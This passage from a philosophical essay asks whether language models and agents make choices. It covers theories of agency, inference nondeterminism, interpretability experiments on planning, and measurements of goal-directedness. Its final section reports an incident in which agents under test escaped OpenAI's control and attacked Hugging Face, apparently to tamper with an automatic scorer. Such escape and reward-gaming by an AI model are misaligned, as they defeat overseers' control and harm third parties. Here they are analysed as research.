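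These conditions explain well what it is to have something at stake, but it is less clear that a system needs this to settle on one option because of a goal. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that language models easily count as agents if having a mind consists in drawing inferences from representations, a view they reject. On that view, what matters when someone reads that it will rain and takes an umbrella is the inference, which a language model can also make. The model can't pick up an umbrella, but it could signal a car to close its roof.

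One objection is that not every output is an action. Someone who reaches for a bicycle acts, but someone blown towards it by the wind doesn't. That's right, but a model that controls a car's roof isn't obviously like the wind. If it closes the roof because the forecast is for rain, and would leave it open if the forecast were dry, then a representation of the weather affects what it does.

Martela's 2025 argument that Voyager, a program that plays Minecraft, has agency depends on whether the program's goals and representations explain what it does, not on whether it keeps itself alive.

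Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, look for a middle position on agency that requires neither life nor consciousness. They think an agent's actions and goals depend on its surroundings, its abilities, and what it has learned and achieved as an individual. For example, the owners of a cat that has taken to pushing things off tables can't predict exactly what it will do next, but they know the kind of thing to expect.

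In 2024, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded that language models weren't yet agents, but that a system with a long-term memory and suitable tools might become one. Suppose two copies of a model work for different companies and keep notes on what they do. If after a year they handled the same request differently because of what had happened to each, they would seem to have the individual history that van Lier and Muñoz-Gil require. Researchers would still need to check whether the notes had changed the copies' goals or only their methods.

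### Which system is supposed to be the agent

Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* that before we ask whether something is an agent, we need to be able to say what it is, where it ends, and whether it is still the same one tomorrow. This is easy with a cat, but one language model can answer thousands of people at once, and several agents can run on the same model, so it isn't obvious what we should count as one agent.

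They give four reasons why agents built on language models are hard to characterize. The model keeps no record of earlier exchanges, its answers vary at random, small changes in wording can produce very different results, and it receives all information about its surroundings as tokens. Adding memory helps, but they point out that the agent's apparent persistence then depends on how someone stores and edits the text. If the software drops the message in which an agent promised not to delete any files, the promise may be lost too.

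This is a good reason not to trust such an agent as we would trust a colleague, but a weaker reason to think that it never chooses. A man who can't form new memories can still choose tea over coffee. Perrier and Bennett allow that an agent might need to keep its identity for only "a very short time". The random variation disappears at temperature zero, apart from the effect of rounding. People are also sensitive to wording, and to many of them an operation that 90% of patients survive sounds better than one that kills 10%. Language models may be more sensitive, but that is a difference of degree. Perrier and Bennett recommend measuring how stable these agents are before, during and after deployment, not that people stop using them.

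### Agency as something people attribute

In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue that agency is a status people give one another in social life, not a property of a single system, so it is a mistake to look for it inside a machine. They argue that this status involves accountability. We treat someone as an agent when we praise or blame her, ask for her reasons, or hold her to a duty. Some languages partly show this in their grammar, so that "the boy" takes a different form in "the boy threw the rock" than in "the boy fell". Anthropologists have used such differences in Samoan to study whom speakers regard as agents.

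Timaite and Castelle examined six definitions of an agent from AI research in the 1990s and found that five left out accountability. One of the six came from the roboticist Tim Smithers, who thought that an observer can't predict a truly autonomous system because it keeps changing how it steers itself. This resembles the argument from unpredictability, but Smithers treated the unpredictability as a result of self-steering, which a coin doesn't have.

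They also warn that companies can benefit from calling their products agents, because doing so lets them shift the blame for what the products do. This worry is reasonable whether or not the products really have goals.

But agency and accountability don't always occur together. In 1386, a court in Falaise, France, had a pig executed for killing a child, but holding the pig accountable didn't give it the ability to weigh right and wrong. A castaway alone on an island answers to nobody, yet she still chooses where to build her hut. Timaite and Castelle could reply that she learned to give reasons among other people. She probably did, but that explains how she became able to choose, and she keeps the ability when she is alone. Their account may be more useful for deciding who should answer for a machine's actions than for finding out how the machine arrived at them.

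Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, also argue that whether a system is an agent depends on the level of abstraction, the set of features we choose to observe. Floridi, in *Levels of Abstraction and the Turing Test*, illustrates levels of abstraction with a game he calls "files-chess". An observer can see which column of the board each piece is in, but not which row. Bishops and rooks look the same when they move sideways, a rook that moves up its column seems to stay still, and captures seem to happen by chance. A second observer sees only the rows. If the two combine their records, they can reconstruct the whole game, and the apparent chance disappears.

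Floridi and Sanders count a system as an agent, at a given level of abstraction, if it changes its state in response to its surroundings, can change its state without being prompted, and can change the rules by which it does so. A finished network on its own, which turns text into probabilities, has no state to change and follows a fixed rule, so it isn't an agent. If we include the software and files around it, the whole system can be one. A new message changes the files, a timer can start the system without a message, and the notes it saves can alter how it handles later messages. Both are correct descriptions of the same machine at different levels of abstraction.

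An email filter that checks for spam every hour and learns from what its owner deletes would pass the same test, though few people would say it chooses which messages to keep. Floridi and Sanders could accept this, because they don't require an agent to have mental states or free will.

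## What measurements of trained networks and working agents show

How predictable a language model is depends on what we want to predict. Developers can forecast its average performance quite well before they build it. A particular ability is harder to forecast, and someone who can't run the model is very unlikely to predict the exact wording of a long answer.

### Averages, abilities and single answers

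To measure average performance, developers give a model texts that weren't in its training data and record the probability it assigns to each token that actually comes next. The measure, called the loss, is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to token $i$. If a model gives "tea" 67% and the text does continue with "tea", the loss on that token is about 0.40. If the text continues with "milk", to which the model gave only 9%, the loss is about 2.41. As developers add data, computing power and settings, the average falls along a smooth curve known as a scaling law. They can therefore train a few small models and extend the curve to estimate the loss of a much larger one.

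*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) pointed out that this predictable loss comes with unpredictable abilities and outputs. A model can gain an ability with little change in its average loss. Suppose 1% of the tokens belong to sums, and a larger model cuts its loss on these from 3 to 1. The overall loss falls by only 0.02, and nobody could tell from that figure that the model had learned to add.

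Researchers have since found ways to forecast some kinds of behaviour as well. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, wanted to know how often a model would give dangerous answers after its release, when a small test beforehand had found none. They worked with the probability that a given question produces such an answer. If question $i$ has probability $p_i$, the chance of at least one dangerous answer to $n$ questions is

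$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$$

With a probability of 1 in 10,000 for every question, the chance is about 10% after 1,000 questions and over 99.99% after 100,000.

Some questions are much riskier than others. Jones and colleagues measured how steeply the risk rose among the ten riskiest questions in a small test, then extended the trend to estimate the risk of the riskiest question in a far larger set. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close, but the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been far larger.

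These forecasts predict how often something happens, not what the model will say to a particular user. Their success doesn't count for or against choice, since a supermarket can predict how many customers will choose to buy bananas on Saturday, and a casino can predict how often a roulette ball, which makes no choices, will land on red.

### Why answers differ at temperature zero

A model's answers to the same question vary mostly because the software draws tokens at random. At temperature zero the software doesn't draw at random, but the answers often still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a blog post from September 2025, explains why.

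Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so they have to round as they add, and the total can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

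Thinking Machines traces the varying order to the number of requests the server is handling. The server processes questions from several users together, and its software splits up the sums differently for large and small groups, so a question can produce slightly different scores at a busy time than at a quiet one. Many engineers thought that the order varied because some parts of a graphics chip happened to finish before others. Thinking Machines disputes this, since a chip that multiplies the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times gets exactly the same result every time. If the server received exactly the same requests again, it would give exactly the same answers. But a user can't see what other people are asking, so she can't predict the answer with certainty even though it is determined.

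These small differences matter only when two tokens have almost equal scores, but then everything the model writes afterwards may change. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or type of chips can also change the answers. The effect was especially strong in reasoning models, where a small early difference can grow into a different chain of reasoning.

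Thinking Machines asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, the most common of which came up 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

The engineers then replaced the parts of the software that add numbers with versions that always add in the same order, however many requests there are. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The repeatable software is slower. In a separate test, a smaller model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with an improved repeatable version.

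### Whether the noise has anything to do with choice

Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues, in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, a preprint from 2025, suggest that this noise might be more than a nuisance, and that it could be a basis for agency. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. If a system is deterministic, its starting state and the laws it follows settle everything it does, which leaves no room for meaning to make a difference.
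2. Nothing is at stake for a program that anyone can restart and run again exactly as before.
3. Rounding errors, which a deep network can amplify as a chaotic system would, make the runs of a large language model unrepeatable.
4. Each run is therefore "mortal" in a sense, which brings the model closer to a living agent.

Under the proposed test, a system must be irreducibly unpredictable and still produce meaningful output that suits the context, so noise alone is not enough. A system fails if someone can remove the randomness without affecting its behaviour.

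By that standard, the model that wrote about Feynman seems to fail, because it still wrote about him after the engineers removed the rounding noise. Thinking Machines doesn't report whether the answers were as good as before, but there is little reason to expect worse ones from the same network doing the same sums in a fixed order. The noisy answers first differed over whether to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" or "New York City", both correct. Whatever led the model to give a birthplace at that point was there with or without the noise.

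Karelin and colleagues attribute the noise partly to the arbitrary order in which parts of a large computer finish their work. Thinking Machines attributes it to the other requests the server is handling. If Thinking Machines is right, the noise isn't irreducible, because a company that recorded all those requests could in principle repeat any run.

Karelin and colleagues also suggest that noise during training may help explain why language models are so capable. Randomness can help a system learn, because a model that always gave the same answer to a practice problem would never discover a better one. But a pseudorandom generator with a known seed can supply that randomness, so training can still be repeatable. In one of Thinking Machines' experiments, rounding differences caused the program that produced a model's practice answers and the program that adjusted the model's settings to compute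 slightly different probabilities. Without a correction, the model's results collapsed partway through training. When the engineers made the two programs match exactly, training went smoothly.

Compatibilists reject the claim that determinism leaves no room for meaning. Even if the claim were right, rounding errors wouldn't make room for meaning, because an error that changes which of two words a model outputs has nothing to do with what either word means. A system also doesn't need noise to have a history of its own, since two copies of a perfectly repeatable model could develop differently if they kept notes on different work.

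So making a language model's output repeatable doesn't seem to remove anything relevant to choice. If the model does choose, the evidence has to come from how the network computes its scores.

### Reading and changing a plan

Researchers can examine that computation directly. A network processes text in a series of stages called layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers for every token. Researchers can record these numbers, change some, and see what the network writes instead.

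In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a model writing a rhyming couplet picks the rhyme word before it writes the line. This might be unexpected of a model that writes one word at a time, since it could write most of the line and then look for any word that rhymed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites this work among several studies in which models selected a later word before producing the ones in between.

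Anthropic's researchers studied rhyme again in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, using a new method called the Jacobian lens. For each word in the vocabulary, they calculated how a small change in the numbers at a given layer would affect the model's tendency to say that word, either immediately or later in the text. They averaged the effect over 1,000 texts so that the result wouldn't depend on any one text. This gives each word a direction, which is a particular pattern of increases and decreases in the numbers. If the numbers contain a lot of the pattern for "fight", the model tends to say "fight", either immediately or later.

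They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night". Before it wrote any of the second line, the lens showed "fight". The model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight."

This could have been a coincidence, or a trace of something that had no influence on the line. To find out, the researchers swapped "fight" for "light". If $h$ is the original list of numbers, $v_{\text{fight}}$ and $v_{\text{light}}$ are the two patterns, and $a$ and $b$ are the amounts of each that $h$ contains, the new list is

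$$h' = h + (a - b)(v_{\text{light}} - v_{\text{fight}})$$

If $h$ contains 5 units of "fight" and 1 of "light", for example, $h'$ contains 1 of "fight" and 5 of "light", and everything else is unchanged. After the swap, the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The word before the rhyme had also changed, from "coming" to "morning", so the planned ending had affected the words that led up to it.

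Another of their tests is closer to an ordinary choice. The researchers gave the model a record of past choices between A and B, ending with A. They told it that the outcome had made it either happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat the choice or switch. In the happy version, the lens showed words such as "repeat", and the model answered A. In the sad version, it showed words such as "switch", and the model answered B. When the researchers swapped these states between the two versions, both answers flipped.

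A third test gives a better idea of how reliable the method is. To say how many legs the animal that spins webs has, a model has to work out that the animal is a spider, though the word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer. The lens showed "spider" at the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this type, such swaps made the expected new answer the most likely one 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

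### What the swaps show about control

List's third condition for free will is that a system's own beliefs, desires or intentions make the difference to what it does. The swaps are good evidence for part of this. When the researchers changed only the planned word, the line changed to suit the new word, so the plan made a difference. Nobody could run this experiment on a coin, because before the toss it has no state standing for heads that could be swapped for one standing for tails.

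An intervention can produce an effect that has little to do with how a system normally works. A surgeon may make a patient's arm rise by stimulating her brain, but this doesn't show that the same cells raise it when she votes. In one series of 192 swaps by Anthropic, 76 had the expected effect, and most of the failures were in cases where the original concept had been only weakly present. This gives some reason to think that the swaps worked by replacing something the model was using.

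The effects were also selective. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped its internal representation of "Spanish" for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens had shown "Spanish" during both tasks, but only the choice of author depended on it. So finding a representation inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it for the task at hand, and researchers have to change the representation and see whether the output changes.

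The swaps show that the states make a difference to what the model does, but not that they are goals. A thermostat's set point also makes a difference, since raising it turns the heating on. The planned rhyme is more impressive because it represents something that hasn't happened yet and affects the steps that lead to it. But a noughts-and-crosses program that looks ahead also represents where its moves will lead, so how much this counts for depends on whether we would call such a program a very simple agent. In the test with A and B, the researchers supplied the options, the outcome and the advice to consider switching, so the model only had to work out which strategy fitted.

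The swaps also don't show whether the model has experiences. Anthropic's paper compares the states it found to the contents of human conscious access, the information a person can report and reason with, but takes no position on whether the model feels anything. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the results don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences. If choice doesn't require consciousness, a system can settle on an option because of a goal whether or not it feels anything.

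### How fully models pursue a goal they are given

When a language model plans a rhyme, the plan covers only one line. People who think of language models as agents usually have in mind longer tasks, in which the model must work toward a goal over many steps.

The 2024 paper *Measuring Goal-Directedness* proposed scoring a system by how well a goal predicts its behaviour. But a system may fail to reach a goal either because it isn't pursuing it or because it isn't able to. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and measure it by

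$$\text{GD} = \frac{R - R_0}{R^* - R_0}$$

Here $R$ is how well the model does on average, $R_0$ is how well it would do by acting at random, and $R^*$ is how well it would do if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks. Random towers average 15 cm, and the model measures well enough to build 17 cm towers, but its towers average 16 cm, so its score is 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring allows.

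In the experiment, each block was between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement had a random error of about 10%. Averaging repeated measurements gives a better estimate because the errors partly cancel out. A single measurement of an 8 cm block is typically off by 0.8 cm, and the average of 16 measurements by 0.2 cm. The researchers told the models this. They first tested how well each model could estimate the height of a single block, and then asked it to build something that required knowing the blocks' heights.

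None of the eight models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored a clear 1 on the tasks that required measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure them several times, but then used the figures it had. One of them was 11.32 cm, which is larger than any of the blocks could be.

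Everitt and colleagues found that longer texts didn't explain why the models did worse on larger tasks. In a test with Gemini 2.0 Flash, telling the model to "really go for it" improved its results a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. The models also ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable about each model.

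A system that acts at random scores 0 by definition, so we wouldn't expect a high score from a coin. But the score measures how fully a model pursues a goal, on the assumption that it has one. A short program that measured every block 16 times and stacked the two tallest would do very well. A low score doesn't show that a model has no goals either, since someone who measures only once can still want a tall tower. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish quickly, which would compete with careful measuring. The models also date from early 2025 or before, so we can infer little about current ones from their scores.

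### A map and a plan inside the network

Arghal and colleagues tested a model's behaviour and also looked inside its network. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, find its way through square grids with walls, one step at a time. The model saw the whole grid as text, with one token per square. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 squares to 15 by 15, and from completely open to maze-like. The model went through each grid ten times, with random sampling switched on.

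On the smallest grids, 97% of the model's moves were on a shortest route to the goal, and on the largest, 79% were. Rotating a grid, reflecting it or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just relying on a habit such as moving right. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key first and reached the goal in every trial.

The model's moves varied more between runs on larger and more crowded grids, where it also made more mistakes. The variation is more plausibly a sign that the model was having difficulty than a sign of agency. If unpredictability indicated agency, the model would have had the most agency where it was worst at reaching its goal. Even on an open grid, an observer might not be able to predict the model's next move, because there are usually several shortest routes, but she could be confident about where it would end up.

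The goal alone does not fully explain one result. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of the trials, and three-quarters of its wasted moves were toward it, a mistake a human player might also make. Arghal and colleagues suggest that keys were often associated with progress in games in the model's training data, and that this association competed with the instruction to reach the goal.

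To see what the network represented, the researchers trained a small separate network, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the large network's internal numbers. The probe identified about 70% to 76% of the squares correctly. On average it placed the model and the goal within two squares of their real positions, but it often missed walls.

A wrong turn might be a sensible move on a faulty map. The researchers worked out the best moves on each reconstructed map and compared them with the model's moves.

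| Grids | Moves that were right on the real grid | Moves that were right on the reconstructed map |
|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 97% | 90% |
| 11 by 11 | 84% | 77% |
| 15 by 15 | 79% | 79% |
| No walls | 100% | 95% |
| Most walls | 67% | 66% |

On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many mistakes came from a poor picture of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness. That would be significant, since acting sensibly on a false belief is typical of agents, as when a woman runs to catch a train she doesn't know has been cancelled.

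But the evidence is weaker than it looks. If the model were choosing its moves from the reconstructed map, the map should predict those moves better than the real grid does, and in the table it never does. Arghal and colleagues reply that they had reduced a blurred map to one position for the model and one for the goal. When they allowed up to ten candidate positions, the maps fitted the moves better than the real grid did. That improvement is partly automatic, because with more candidates, any move is more likely to be right for at least one of them.

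Another probe tested for plans. Just before the model moved, the probe could predict its next move 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The probe predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7% of cases from the network's state before it began to reason in writing, compared with 0.1% for guessing. So the network contains some information about moves it hasn't made yet, though not much about those several steps ahead.

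The Spanish passage shows why a probe isn't enough. Arghal and colleagues also tried replacing parts of the network's state with the corresponding parts from a grid where the model or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the moves only when they did it at every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. Changing a single layer where the probes had read the map had no effect. They therefore leave open whether the map and the plan cause the moves. The evidence that an internal plan affects the output is stronger for Anthropic's rhymes than for these routes.

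### Agents that surprised the people testing them

Laboratory tasks are simple partly because the researchers choose the goal. In July 2026, without anyone asking them to, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the company's control and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines how the agents behaved. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of the agents' activity, including the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked. One of the investigators later wrote a post on Planned Obsolescence titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

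Although the attack was a surprise, the investigators could make sense of it afterwards. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, reports that the agents were taking a test scored by an automatic program. About 700 of them joined the attack, and the reason they gave most often was that they wanted to learn how the program worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. Some gave other reasons, such as finding the solution to a particular task. The agents also wrongly feared that the program would fail them for obvious cheating, and some of what they did makes sense only in light of that mistake.

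A single apparent aim, to get a good score, connects many of the agents' actions that would otherwise seem unrelated. It explains why they examined the scoring program in particular and put effort into learning more about it. By contrast, if a coin lands heads, tails, tails, heads, tails and heads, nobody can later find an aim that explains why the third toss had to be tails.

But it is easier to find an aim in hindsight than to predict one. Someone determined to find a purpose in the six tosses could say that the coin was trying to land equally often on each side, which it did. This explanation is worthless because the same person would have found another if the coin had landed heads every time. An aim explains something only if it rules out much of what might have happened instead. The wish for a good score does, since it would be a poor explanation if the agents had, for example, spent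 the week collecting pictures unrelated to their task.

The 700 agents don't count as 700 independent pieces of evidence, because most of them ran on the same model and they exchanged messages, so one agent's idea could spread to hundreds of others. Their written reasoning gives the investigators useful evidence beyond the actions themselves. But a model can write down a reason that had little influence on what it did, just as people sometimes explain their own behaviour wrongly.

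Experimenters could test the explanation in a safe copy of the situation by telling some agents that a person would mark the test and that the automatic scorer was no longer in use. If the agents were pursuing a good score, they should stop studying the scorer and perhaps start studying the person. If they kept studying the scorer, a good score would not be their goal, or at least not their only one.
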